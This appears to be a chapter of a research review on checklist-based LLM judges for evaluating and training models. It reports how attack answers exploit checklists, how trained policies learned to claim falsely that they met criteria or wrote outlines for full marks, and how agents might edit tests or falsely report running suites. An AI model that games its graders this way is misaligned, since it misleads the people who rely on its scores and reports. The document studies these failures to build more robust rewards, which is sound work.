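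The 4% in the experiment came from a few criteria that rejected nearly all correct reports, not from small errors of this kind. Twelve independent criteria would produce that figure only if each passed just 77% of correct reports. Asgari and colleagues found that the product of the separate pass rates predicted the observed rate to within 2 percentage points across twelve versions of the checklists. This is weak evidence that the errors are independent, because the test had only three correct reports per system. If one criterion rejects all three, the product and the observed rate are both zero whatever the other criteria do.

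An overly strict checklist can look good in testing, because developers often build test sets by planting faults, which can leave few correct reports in the set. With another set of generated criteria, the judge passed 5.6% of correct reports and caught 98.6% of flawed ones. Its verdicts would be right 89% of the time on a test set in which 90% of the reports are flawed, but only 52% of the time, barely better than chance, on an evenly divided set. To see the problem, a developer needs to know both how many correct reports the judge passes and how many flawed ones it catches.

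In training with a weighted score, an unnecessary criterion would reward the agent for adding material that nobody asked for, though it wouldn't make a correct report fail outright. Similar incentives led the medical policies that Mahmoud and colleagues trained to write answers nearly three times as long.

### Finding the criterion responsible

To trace a checklist's strictness to single criteria, Asgari and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's result among its members. Here the members are the criteria, and the result is the rejection of a report. Imagine adding the criteria to an empty checklist in random order. The report fails as soon as the first criterion it doesn't meet is added. If $F$ is the set of criteria the report fails, each member of $F$ is equally likely to come first, so the share of criterion $j$ is

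$$\phi_j = \begin{cases} 1/|F| & \text{if } j \in F\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A criterion's catch credit is the sum of its shares over all flawed reports, and its blame is the sum over correct reports. If a flawed report fails only that criterion, the criterion has a unique catch, and deleting it would let the report through. The calculation uses verdicts the judge has already given, so it needs no further grading.

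A larger version of the test had nine reports per system. Six of the reports for the system with the payroll files were flawed, and the hand-written criteria earned the following credit.

| Hand-written criterion | Catch credit | Unique catches |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the public payroll files | 0.25 | 0 |
| Places them in the right storage account | 0.25 | 0 |
| Claims no exposure that doesn't exist | 2.25 | 2 |
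| Treats a deliberately public folder as expected | 0.25 | 0 |
| Claims no attack that the inventory doesn't support | 1.00 | 1 |
| Reports that logging is off | 1.00 | 1 |

The credits add up to 5 because the judge caught five of the six flawed reports. No criterion gets any blame because all the correct reports passed. But with the generated checklists for all twelve systems, the judge rejected 34 of 36 correct reports, and the criteria shared the blame.

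Three criteria in the table have no unique catches, but they may still be needed. None of the nine reports left out the payroll files. If a later report did, it could pass without the first two criteria, despite missing the most serious weakness in the system. Asgari and colleagues warn that a criterion with no credit may only lack a test case. Two criteria that each look redundant may also catch the same failures, so a developer has to recalculate the unique catches after every deletion.

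After writing the criteria by hand, the researchers added another weakness to each inventory and a sixth flawed report that failed to mention it. The checklist didn't cover the added weakness, and all twelve of these reports passed. The researchers then showed Opus 36 reports from four of the systems, each marked pass or fail, and had it revise a generated checklist. Opus dropped the requirement for recommendations and added an open criterion asking whether the report covered every other weakness in the inventory. With the new checklists, the judge caught all twelve omissions, and the share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to about 83%. The open criterion worked because the judge could compare the report with an inventory, but a judge grading a bug fix has no list of everything that could be wrong with it.

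### How far the 72 reports generalise

Only 24 of the 72 reports were correct. Even if those 24 were independent, the true pass rate could be anywhere from 79% to nearly 100% for the hand-written criteria, and from almost 0% to 21% for the generated ones. The gap is too wide to be chance, but differences of a few points mean little.

The experiment doesn't show that people write better criteria than models. The researchers wrote their criteria for weaknesses they had planted themselves, whereas Opus saw only the inventories. Opus also had to write exactly twelve criteria and wasn't told that recommendations were optional. A company that wants recommendations in its security reports might prefer Opus's standard.

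The finding that the choice of judge matters little also comes from only three recent Claude models checking short reports against an inventory. When Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B grade with the same medical and scientific checklists, GPT-4o-mini gave far more false credit. Changing the judge probably makes less difference when the criteria are easy to check.

Asgari and colleagues found that content had the same effect on answers labelled by people. They took 160 responses from RAGTruth, a collection in which annotators marked claims that the source documents didn't support. Without a checklist, Sonnet passed 80.6% of the faithful responses and caught 88.1% of the unfaithful ones. With ten generated criteria, it caught 95.0% of the unfaithful responses but passed only 41.2% of the faithful ones. Answering from several passages takes some inference, so more than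 half of the 40 faithful answers to questions failed a criterion against conclusions that went beyond what the source directly supported. Format did matter here, since the judge passed 75.0% of the faithful responses when it read the same ten criteria as a paragraph and gave one overall verdict. The drop was smaller on SummEdits, a set of conversation summaries, where ten criteria lowered the pass rate for accurate summaries from 91.1% to 76.7%.

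### When checklists improve agreement with people

A checklist may also be unnecessary. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tested checklists that GPT-4o wrote in six styles, with eight models as judges. They also tested selective use, where each judge first gave ten verdicts without a checklist and received one only if those verdicts disagreed enough.

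Checklists helped most when the judge had to choose the better of two answers. On 885 pairs, six of the eight judges were least accurate with no checklist. Using checklists selectively made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist style when judges compared pairs, but in none of the 48 when they scored single answers from 1 to 5. No checklist style was always best, and criteria that stated what the answer should contain worked well for some judges but not others.

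The result for single answers is discouraging for training, where judges usually score each attempt separately. But the researchers had only 250 scored answers, and the experts who scored them agreed only moderately (correlations of 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones), so a real improvement could be hard to detect.

Furuhashi and colleagues also removed criteria one at a time, using Qwen2.5-7B as the judge. In checklists that had lowered the judge's agreement with people, removing a criterion raised agreement for about 40% of the criteria. Most of these increases were very small, so random variation in the judge's scores could account for many of them. The researchers read a sample of the criteria whose removal had helped and considered more than 85% of them usable. Most of the usable ones matched criteria that people had written for the same tasks. A reasonable criterion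 can still lower agreement if the judge applies it badly or if human graders don't follow it.

How much a criterion improves the judge's agreement with people on ordinary answers is also a poor guide to whether it will prevent reward hacking. For example, a rule against editing tests would hardly improve agreement on a sample where no agent had edited a test, but it might be essential once training begins.

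### Criteria that reward impossible answers

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when someone tries to exploit a checklist. Its 169 tasks have no honest answer of the kind requested. Each consists of a few documents and a question worded to elicit a firm conclusion. The evidence may be too weak, for example, or credible sources may contradict each other. In other tasks, the question assumes something false, presupposes a claim that no document supports, or asks for a complete list that nobody could complete. In still others, one document undercuts evidence that otherwise seems to settle the question. An honest answer explains the obstacle. For each task, a certificate lists what such an answer must include and which claims it may not make.

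A model that hasn't seen the certificate writes a 100-point checklist from the question and documents. Claude Opus 5 then reads the checklist and writes an attack answer designed to score as high as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores this answer and an honest reference answer. The attack succeeds if the attack answer scores at least as high as the honest one and Opus 5, acting as a verifier, finds that the attack answer violates the certificate.

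One task required a single percentage for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19. The documents reported no trials of prevention. A checklist written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for the answer 0.0%, on the grounds that no trial existed. The attacking model answered 0.0% and scored 100. The honest answer, which explained that the documents gave no basis for a probability, scored 36. The judge applied the checklist correctly, so a more accurate judge would have made no difference.

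Across 150 tasks and eleven models that wrote checklists, attacks succeeded 8% of the time against Opus 5's checklists and 26% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini's. Attacks on the checklists of three Claude models succeeded 52% to 60% of the time when the evidence was too weak for an answer, but never when the question had a false premise. These checklists apparently required answers to reject a false assumption but often failed to reward an answer that left the question open.

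On 45 difficult tasks, attacks succeeded against 36% to 98% of the generated checklists, depending on the model that wrote them. Qin and colleagues chose these tasks because earlier checklists had failed on them, which partly explains the high rates. For comparison, they tested a generic checklist that asked for decisive, well-cited answers and penalised hedging. Attacks on it succeeded 64% of the time. Checklists from seven of the eleven models did worse, and the researchers suggest that specific criteria can give the attacker a list of false claims to make. But checklists from the other four models did better, so specific criteria don't always have this effect.

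The absolute rates are uncertain because they depend on the verifier. On the same 45 attacks with the same scores, the success rate was 33% with Opus 5 as the verifier, 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Generated checklists did better without an attacker. Claude Sonnet wrote five answers to each of 18 of the difficult tasks without seeing the checklist. On all 13 tasks with at least one honest answer, the answer that scored highest on the checklist was honest. A policy in training falls between these cases, because it doesn't read the checklist but makes thousands of attempts and learns from the score of each.

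### Attacking a checklist before training

A developer can use such attacks to improve a checklist, repairing it after each one that succeeds. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this process. A model writes a checklist for a task. An attacking model then writes an answer that is meant to meet every criterion but still fail the task, and it names the defect. If a verifier gives the answer full marks, a quality judge that hasn't seen the checklist decides whether the defect is real and serious. If so, a repairing model revises the checklist. The revision is kept only if the flawed answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model finds that the revision preserved the other valid criteria. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three without an accepted change.

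In one example, a checklist tests only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks, so the repair adds the missing criterion about location. In another, the checklist requires a definition of convergence without specifying what a correct definition contains, and the repair adds those details. Each revised criterion must test one thing, include the facts needed to judge it and not overlap with the others. Including the facts may also reduce shared errors, because the judge relies less on its own knowledge, but a wrong fact would mislead every judge that used the criterion.

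Yang and colleagues tested the checklists on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. On average, the judge scored the better answer higher 77.1% of the time with the repaired checklists, versus 70.1% with the originals and 74.0% with the best competing method. The repaired checklists were only slightly longer, averaging 4.66 criteria on one group of tasks, up from 4.36.

The attacking model had to write out a flawed answer for the repair to help much. When it only described possible defects, accuracy was 71.7%, little better than with no repair. When it wrote answers that met the criteria but weren't deliberately flawed, and the quality judge didn't check them, accuracy was 72.8%. A model that criticises a checklist without writing a flawed answer may propose requirements that good answers don't need, much as Opus did with the security reports.

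The researchers then trained three small Qwen models on 2,000 real user requests, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The table shows how often each model beat a reference model on AlpacaEval 2.0, after correcting for answer length.

| Policy | Before training | Trained on original checklists | Trained on repaired checklists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6% | 18.2% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 30.2% | 33.6% |
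| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 42.4% |

The repaired checklists gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three benchmarks. The trained models also improved on a difficult subset of HealthBench, although their training hadn't focused on medicine. These gains are good evidence that the repaired checklists are better rewards, but only indirect evidence that they reduce reward hacking, because the researchers didn't track the proxy score against a reference score during training. GPT-4.1, which graded the benchmarks, is closely related to the training judge, so it may have missed the same faults.

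The method's other weakness is that one model writes, attacks, checks and repairs the checklist. If that model doesn't classify something as a defect, it won't attack the checklist on that point or confirm the defect if it appears by accident. Using models from other families to attack the checklist and judge quality would be a sensible precaution, though Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

### Penalties for faults

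Many of these repairs add a criterion that penalises a fault. The case for such criteria is strong where a checklist mostly rewards including things, as the medical checklists studied by Mahmoud and colleagues did. In the security system with the payroll files, three of the four unique catches came from criteria that forbade invented weaknesses or unsupported claims about attacks. Qin and colleagues turned each task's certificate into a checklist that gave zero to any answer making a forbidden claim, and no attack succeeded on the 45 difficult tasks. The verifier used the same certificates, so this shows that penalties can work when their author already knows which claims are false. A general warning was less effective. When the researchers told models to write checklists that rewarded faithful use of the evidence and penalised overclaiming, the attacks' success rate fell from 36% to 22%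 for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only the change for Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and only before correction for multiple tests.

A broad prohibition can make a judge reject good work, as the rule against inference did on RAGTruth. Pombal and colleagues also found that judges were slightly more inclined to favour their own answers when applying negative criteria.

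The second objection matters more for benchmarks than for training. Suppose a fault costs $w$ points, the judge detects it with probability $d$ when it is present, and reports it by mistake with probability $f$ when it isn't. On average, a clean run then scores

$$w\,(d-f)$$

points more than one with the fault. Without the criterion, the difference is zero. If $w$ is 2 and $f$ is 5%, a judge that catches 90% of the faults in unrelated models' work creates a difference of 1.7 points. If it catches only 80% in its own family's work, the difference there is still 1.5, so the penalty still discourages the fault in training. In a benchmark, the same judge gives its relatives an unfair advantage. If every model commits the fault in half of its runs, related models gain 0.1 points per run over the others, or 0.01 on a ten-point checklist scored from 0 to 1. That could change the order of two systems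 with nearly equal scores.

Training may also lower $d$, because the faults that survive are the ones the judge misses. An agent penalised for editing tests might learn to write special cases for the test inputs instead.

Nobody has yet measured how these effects balance out. An experiment could train copies of one policy on checklists that differed only in the share of weight they gave to faults: 0%, 10%, 25% or 50%. A judge from the policy's own family would grade half of the copies, and an equally accurate judge from another family would grade the rest. Other checklists would reword the same prohibitions as positive requirements, to separate the effect of wording from that of content. People who hadn't seen the checklists would compare the finished work, and the researchers would plant faults to find out what each judge missed. If omission is the greater danger, quality should rise with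 the weight on faults under both judges. If self-preference cancels the benefit, quality should rise only under the unrelated judge. The researchers would need to repeat each condition several times and watch for policies that avoid faults by attempting less.

### The bug-fixing checklist, line by line

The bug-fixing checklist that is tied to logged events still has compound criteria and omissions. The revision below also uses results the operator obtains after the run.

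| Earlier criterion (weight) | Revised criterion (weight) | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the failure first (2) | Before the first edit, the log shows the failing case producing the reported error (1) | An agent can fix an obvious bug without this step, and Asgari and colleagues found that unnecessary requirements reject correct work. |
| Changed the code at the cause (3) | The failing case passes when the operator runs it on the final code (2) | The earlier criterion had two parts. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges often give credit when only one part is met. |
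| | Variants of the failing case that the agent has not seen also pass (2) | "At the cause" left too much to the judge. An attack like those in *Rubric Armor* could pass by special-casing one input. |
| Ran the full test suite afterwards (2) | After the last edit, the log shows the command for the full suite, with no tests filtered out (1) | This separates starting the tests from finishing them, again to avoid credit for half of a criterion. |
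| | That command ran to the end (1) | |
| Said what was left untested (1) | Unchanged (1) | It already tests one thing, and the log contains the facts needed to judge it. |
| Edited a test to make it pass (−2) | An existing test checks less than before, and the bug report did not call for that change (−2) | Some tests are wrong and need correcting. The RAGTruth result shows how a broad prohibition can reject good work. |
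| None | The change removes something users could do before, and the bug report did not ask for this (−2) | The agent that deleted a whole feature met all the original criteria. |
| None | The changed code writes a password or other secret to a log (−3) | The fix that logged passwords also scored 1.0. A specific fault is easier to check than a general demand for safe code. |

The repair that relied on the order of tied records now fails if one of the operator's variants contains such records. An open criterion about any other serious fault caught the omissions in the security reports, but there the judge had an inventory to check against. Here it would have to find the faults itself, and it would probably miss those it shares with the agent. The operator could instead ask people to review some high-scoring runs without the checklist and write a specific criterion for each new fault they find.

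Under the formula that counts avoided faults as credit, the fix that logs passwords now scores 12/15 (0.8) instead of 1.0, which is still high for a fix that few companies would release. An agent that does nothing scores 7/15 (about 0.47), up from 0.2, because it commits none of the three faults. The formula causes both results, so rewording the criteria won't correct them.

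## How to score and revise a checklist

The revised bug-fixing checklist gives more sensible results with the other common formula, which subtracts penalties from the points earned and divides by the positive weights only. The fix that logs passwords then scores 5/8 (about 0.63) instead of 0.8, and the agent that does nothing scores 0. A company that would never release code that logs passwords could also set the score of any such run to zero, but then a single false alarm from the judge would give a good run a zero.

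### Overall verdicts that depart from the criteria

Many judges read a checklist but give an overall verdict themselves instead of leaving the total to a formula. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, measured how well the criteria explain such verdicts. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests on which a judge compares each model's answer with a baseline answer. The judge scored the pair on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how much each criterion mattered for that request, and then chose a winner or a tie. The researchers looked for the weights $\beta_j$ that best predict the overall verdict $o$ from the five scores $f_j$:

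$$o = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5}\beta_j f_j + \varepsilon$$

A judge that combined its scores consistently would leave little variation in the error term $\varepsilon$. Adding squares and products of the scores explained only 2 to 4 percentage points more of the variation in overall verdicts. The table shows the variation that was still unexplained.

| Judge | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
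| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0% to 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4% to 90.5% |

Some of this variation may be legitimate. The judges had instructions to weigh the criteria differently for different requests, but the equation uses the same weights throughout, so it can't fully predict even a judge that follows its instructions. The software also recorded "no preference" when it couldn't read a verdict.

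A low figure doesn't prove that the judge followed the checklist either, because a judge could pick a winner first and then give it high marks for everything. Feuer and colleagues found signs of this. Scores on most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93, even though a complete answer is often less concise. The judges they tested are now old, and they used only one benchmark, so current judges may do much better. A developer can easily repeat the test, since it needs only the scores and verdicts.

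If the judge returns only separate verdicts and a program adds them up, the total is always based on the checklist items, but the judge's general impression can still affect each verdict. Adding up verdicts isn't always better for training, since Gunjal and colleagues got their best results from an overall rating guided by the criteria. An overall rating may reward good qualities that nobody listed. But it may also reward an unlisted quality that a policy can exploit, and then nobody can tell from the checklist why the score rose.

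### Making the judge quote its evidence

Separate verdicts don't protect against an answer that merely claims to meet the criteria. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a policy that learned to make such claims. They first trained a Qwen2.5 model to imitate answers from a larger model that had seen the checklists and been told to maximise the score. They then trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning on science questions, with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

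One task was to derive a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics, under a constraint. The trained policy wrote that it had presented the derivation, that its answer was at least 7,000 words and that it met the criteria. The judge gave it full marks. Another policy, which wrote out actual formulas, scored 0.648.

After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for phrases of this kind flagged 3,082 of 4,096 responses. Wang and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, this time with instructions to give no credit for bare claims and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. The average score of all 4,096 responses fell from 0.830 to 0.422. It fell further, to 0.404, after checks on the quotations removed credit where the quoted text was missing, was only a heading or only asked for an answer. The other responses kept their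 scores, so the flagged ones lost about 0.57 each on average.

The new prompt both forbade credit for claims and required quotations, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. The prohibition alone may account for most of the fall. But judges don't always follow instructions. Those studied by Mahmoud and colleagues often credited half-met criteria even though the prompt told them not to. A program or a person can at least check a quotation.

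The policy probably picked up the habit from the answers it imitated, which a model had written to maximise the score. When the researchers instead trained the smaller model to match the larger one's word-by-word predictions on the smaller model's own answers, the phrase search flagged only 1.7% of responses at the same stage. Regrading lowered that policy's score only from 0.894 to 0.889.

Removing the instruction to maximise the score didn't solve the problem for the imitating model. In a separate run without that instruction, the policy learned to write outlines instead of answers. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it wrote instructions to provide an example and discuss the performance implications, and the judge gave the response 30 out of 30. Regrading flagged responses in that run lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

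Requiring quotations doesn't expose false statements, because the judge can quote a false statement as easily as a true one. For the repair that relied on the order of tied records, a judge that shared the agent's misconception would quote the faulty line as proof that the agent had fixed the cause. Wang and colleagues used a similar prompt with GPT-4o-mini for their final comparisons. They instructed the judge not to treat ordinary mistakes or invented facts as gaming, and they let it omit quotations for properties of the whole response, such as length, that no single line can show.

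The researchers used quotation to regrade finished answers, not to supply rewards. A policy trained against a judge that quotes answers might learn to write one quotable sentence for every criterion. When the policy is an agent, the operator can make this harder by accepting quotations only from the log of commands and results, which the agent doesn't write.

### Scoring a random part of the checklist

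A policy can exploit a criterion more easily when the reward includes it at every training step. If many checklists ask for a well-organised answer, the policy can start every answer with a neat bulleted list, whatever the question. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make such tricks less reliable by leaving out a random part of each checklist at each step.

They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The checklists averaged about 30 criteria in medicine and 27 in science. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the Qwen3 models' answers to separate test questions. Claude's grades served as the reference score. Claude cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, which made it too expensive to grade every training attempt. The test checklists shared no criteria with the training ones,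 so the reference score could also show whether the Qwen3 models neglected qualities that the training checklists left out.

Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical model's reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score rose to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. In science, the reference score fell by 21.5 points from its peak to about 46% at step 600. By then, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. A reference judge that was merely stricter would have given lower scores throughout, but its scores wouldn't have fallen while the proxy score rose. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't rule out a reference judge whose errors change as the writing changes.

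### The masked score

For each task and training step, the software draws a mask $m$, in which $m_k$ is 1 if criterion $k$ counts and 0 if it doesn't. The score of a response is then

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k\,w_k\,s_k}{\sum_k m_k\,w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of the criterion and $s_k$ is the judge's verdict, 1 or 0. The mask leaves out a chosen fraction $f$ of the criteria but always keeps at least three.

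All attempts at the same task must share one mask, because training compares them with one another. For example, two identical runs might meet all four positive criteria of the original bug-fixing checklist except running the full test suite. If one run's mask leaves out that criterion and the other's leaves out the criterion about the cause, the first run scores 6/6 and the second scores 3/5. Training would then favour one of two identical runs, whereas a shared mask always gives them the same score.

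The next table compares two runs on the same four criteria. In the honest run, the agent says what it left untested. In the other, it falsely claims to have run the full suite, and the judge believes it.

| Criterion left out (weight) | Honest run | Run with the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6/8 = 0.75 | 7/8 = 0.88 |
| Reproduced the failure first (2) | 4/6 = 0.67 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Changed the code at the cause (3) | 3/5 = 0.60 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
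| Ran the full test suite afterwards (2) | 6/6 = 1.00 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Said what was left untested (1) | 5/7 = 0.71 | 7/7 = 1.00 |

The honest run wins only when the mask leaves out the criterion the other run exploits. Dropout therefore makes the reward for the claim less regular, but doesn't remove the incentive to make it.

Yang and colleagues analyse this for masks that leave out each criterion independently. For the lead $L$ of one run over another, in points before division, their result becomes

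$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{masked}}] = (1-f)\,L, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[L_{\text{masked}}] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,d_k^2$$

where $d_k$ is the difference between the two verdicts on criterion $k$. On average, dropout only shrinks every lead by the same proportion, which the training algorithm largely cancels out when it rescales the scores. The variance is what distinguishes one kind of lead from another. Suppose $f$ is 0.5 and a run leads by four points. The average masked lead is two points, but its standard deviation is 2 if the lead comes from a single criterion and 1 if it comes from four one-point criteria. Learning from a noisy reward is slower, so the policy should learn tricks aimed at one criterion more slowly than broad improvements. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as an established explanation of their results.

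### What dropout achieved

The table gives the average reference scores late in training, from step 400 to step 600.

| Model size | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 30% | Medicine, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

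Dropout raised the late score by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science, and never lowered it. It slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Even with half the criteria left out, the 8-billion-parameter science model fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini still credited 34.7% of that model's test criteria against Claude's judgement, down from 43.4%.

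The medical gains are uncertain. The researchers repeated only one of these settings, the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout. The second run scored 23.1, no better than the run without dropout, so the 3-point gain may be chance. The 7-point gain in science is more credible because it is more than twice the difference between the two runs of that medical setting, and because dropout helped in all six science comparisons.

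Three findings suggest that dropout didn't look better merely because it slowed training. The three large science models all peaked near step 200, the scores on the full training checklists hardly differed, and the advantage lasted when the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter models for longer. The peaks were about equally high with and without dropout, so a developer who regularly checks a reference score and keeps the best version would gain little from it. Dropout is more useful to someone who can't run those checks.

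In medicine, leaving out 20% to 50% of the criteria gave higher late scores than the untreated run. Leaving out 60% gave a score half a point lower than the untreated run's, perhaps because too little of the checklist remained. The researchers also tried the opposite approach, giving more weight to criteria on which the attempts differed most. This produced a late score of 27.0%, the lowest of all the medical runs at that model size. They suspect it concentrated the reward on the criteria the policy was learning to exploit.

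Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. One medical checklist has three criteria about the same fact, that an elbow injury common in small children becomes rarer after the age of five. If the software leaves out each of $r$ such criteria independently with probability $f$, it removes all of them with probability only $f^r$. For three criteria and $f = 0.5$, that is 12.5%. In the other 87.5% of cases, at least one criterion remains and the same sentence still earns credit. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and left out whole groups, which removes the requirement with probability $f$.

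Grouping raised the late reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across the six combinations of subject and model size. The 2.8-point gain again comes from the 4-billion-parameter medical model, which was run twice with each method, and it compares the later runs. In the earlier runs, grouping scored lower, at 25.1 against 26.2.

### Adding and replacing criteria during training

Dropout can't add a missing criterion or restore the value of one that every attempt already meets. *RARE* (2026) calls a criterion saturated once all eight attempts at a task get full credit for it, and shows that more and more of the initial criteria become saturated during training. A saturated criterion no longer helps to tell good attempts from bad ones. But saturation doesn't always mean that the policy has learned what the criterion was for. In the science run where the policy praised its own answers,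 all eight attempts got full marks on the whole checklist for 41.2% of the questions. Replacing those criteria as if they had been achieved would have been a mistake, so a developer should check a saturated criterion with a stronger judge before removing it.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to add criteria to a human-written checklist during training. At each step, the current policy and a comparison model each answer a question several times. The comparison model is either the original model or the policy from the previous step. A separate model reads eight pairs of these answers and writes weighted criteria for differences that the checklist doesn't cover. The software then merges duplicates, adds about eight new criteria to the original ones, scores the answers and updates the policy.

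For example, a checklist for a question about testing for carbon dioxide might require only that the answer mention limewater turning milky. Two answers could then earn full marks even if one also contains irrelevant chemistry. Someone who compares them can notice the padding and add a criterion against it.

When the previous policy supplied the answers for comparison, this method achieved a win rate of 55.0% on AlpacaEval, up from 46.4% with training on the human-written checklists alone. After correction for answer length, the rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers seem to account for much of the gain. On GPQA-Diamond, whose questions have fixed answers, accuracy rose from 36.2% to 38.1%. A reviser that read single answers instead of pairs produced smaller gains on AlpacaEval and lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond to 33.6%.

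*DR Tulu* (2025) applies a similar method to research agents that search for sources. A model first writes criteria using search results. During training, the reviser compares several complete run records for the same question, including the searches, and writes new criteria based on the differences. A cap on active criteria keeps the checklist from growing indefinitely. When the policy began to put irrelevant code into its answers, the revised checklists penalised it, and fewer answers contained code. This shows that revision can reduce a particular fault, but not that the answers improved overall.

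*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) goes further and writes a new checklist for every group of answers. It also trains the reviser. In each round, the reviser reads a group of answers from the current policy and writes criteria, and a judge that doesn't change during training applies them. The reviser's reward has two parts. One favours criteria that divide the group:

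$$R_{\text{disc}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,\bar{v}_k(1-\bar{v}_k)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $\bar{v}_k$ is the share of answers that meet criterion $k$. The expression $\bar{v}_k(1-\bar{v}_k)$ is 0 if all or none of the answers meet the criterion and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if exactly half do. It would be just as high if the worse half met the criterion. The other part of the reward therefore applies the new criteria to a separate set of answers whose ranking is already known, and favours checklists that reproduce the ranking. After the reviser's update, the policy trains on its checklists, and the next round begins with the changed policy.

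An 8-billion-parameter policy trained this way won 67.1% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, up from 38.5% before training. When trained with fixed checklists from a 235-billion-parameter model, it won 58.5%. In a second round of training, an updated reviser produced larger gains than the old one on all four writing benchmarks. This supports revising checklists over just writing better criteria at the start.

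The reward for dividing the answers resembles the reweighting that did badly in Yang and colleagues' medical test, because both favour criteria on which attempts differ. The known rankings may prevent the same failure, but *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* measures their effect on the reviser's accuracy, not on reward hacking. Removing the rankings lowered the reviser's average accuracy on six preference benchmarks only slightly, from 58.1% to 56.9%.

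Revision also isn't useful at every step. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) proposes deciding how to use each group of attempts. If the scores differ, the method uses the group to train the policy. If the attempts differ but the scores don't, the checklist has failed to distinguish them, and the group helps train the reviser. The method leaves groups of nearly identical attempts out of the policy's training.

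### A reviser with the policy's blind spots

A reviser that works from differences between attempts can't find a fault they all share. If every attempt at the bug fix relies on the order of tied records, comparing them won't reveal the mistake. Rezaei and colleagues told their reviser not to introduce criteria from its own knowledge, which protects against invented requirements but also prevents it from adding a criterion for a quality that every answer lacks. If one attempt does sort the tied records properly, a reviser that makes the same mistake as the policy may treat the extra code as needless complexity and write a criterion against it, which would make the checklist worse.

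No published experiment seems to have tested this directly. Rezaei and colleagues trained a Qwen policy with OpenAI's o3-mini as the reviser, so the policy and the reviser came from different developers, but their judge, GPT-4.1-mini, also came from OpenAI. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric*, the policy and the reviser began as copies of the same Qwen3 model. The policy still improved according to DeepSeek and OpenAI judges, so a shared origin doesn't prevent improvement. But the shared origin may have left some faults uncorrected, and those judges could have missed them too.

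A direct test could continue training two copies of the same saved policy, each with a different reviser. The revisers would be equally capable, but one would come from the policy's model family and the other from a different family. The researchers would choose tasks on which the policy is known to make particular mistakes and count how many of those mistakes led to a correct new criterion. They would also need some attempts without the mistake, so that the revisers could compare attempts with and without it.

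### Costs and remaining faults

*EvoRubrics* (2026), which describes another revision method, compares the number of calls to outside models per training step. For 32 attempts, a fixed checklist needs 32 calls, the method of Rezaei and colleagues needs 40, and the EvoRubrics method needs about 80. The 40 calls include only one revision call per question, so comparing eight pairs separately would take more calls.

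| Change | Fault it addresses | Added cost | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program adds up separate verdicts | Overall verdicts that depart from the criteria | Almost none | False credit within a criterion |
| The judge quotes its evidence | Credit for claims, headings and outlines | Longer verdicts and a program to check them | False statements, and qualities of the whole response |
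| Training scores a random part of the checklist | Tricks that satisfy one criterion every time | No extra judge calls, and one sorting of the criteria if near-duplicates are grouped | Omissions, and false credit that continues on average |
| A reviser changes the checklist | Saturated criteria and new faults | At least 25% more calls in the comparison above | Faults shared by all attempts or by the reviser |

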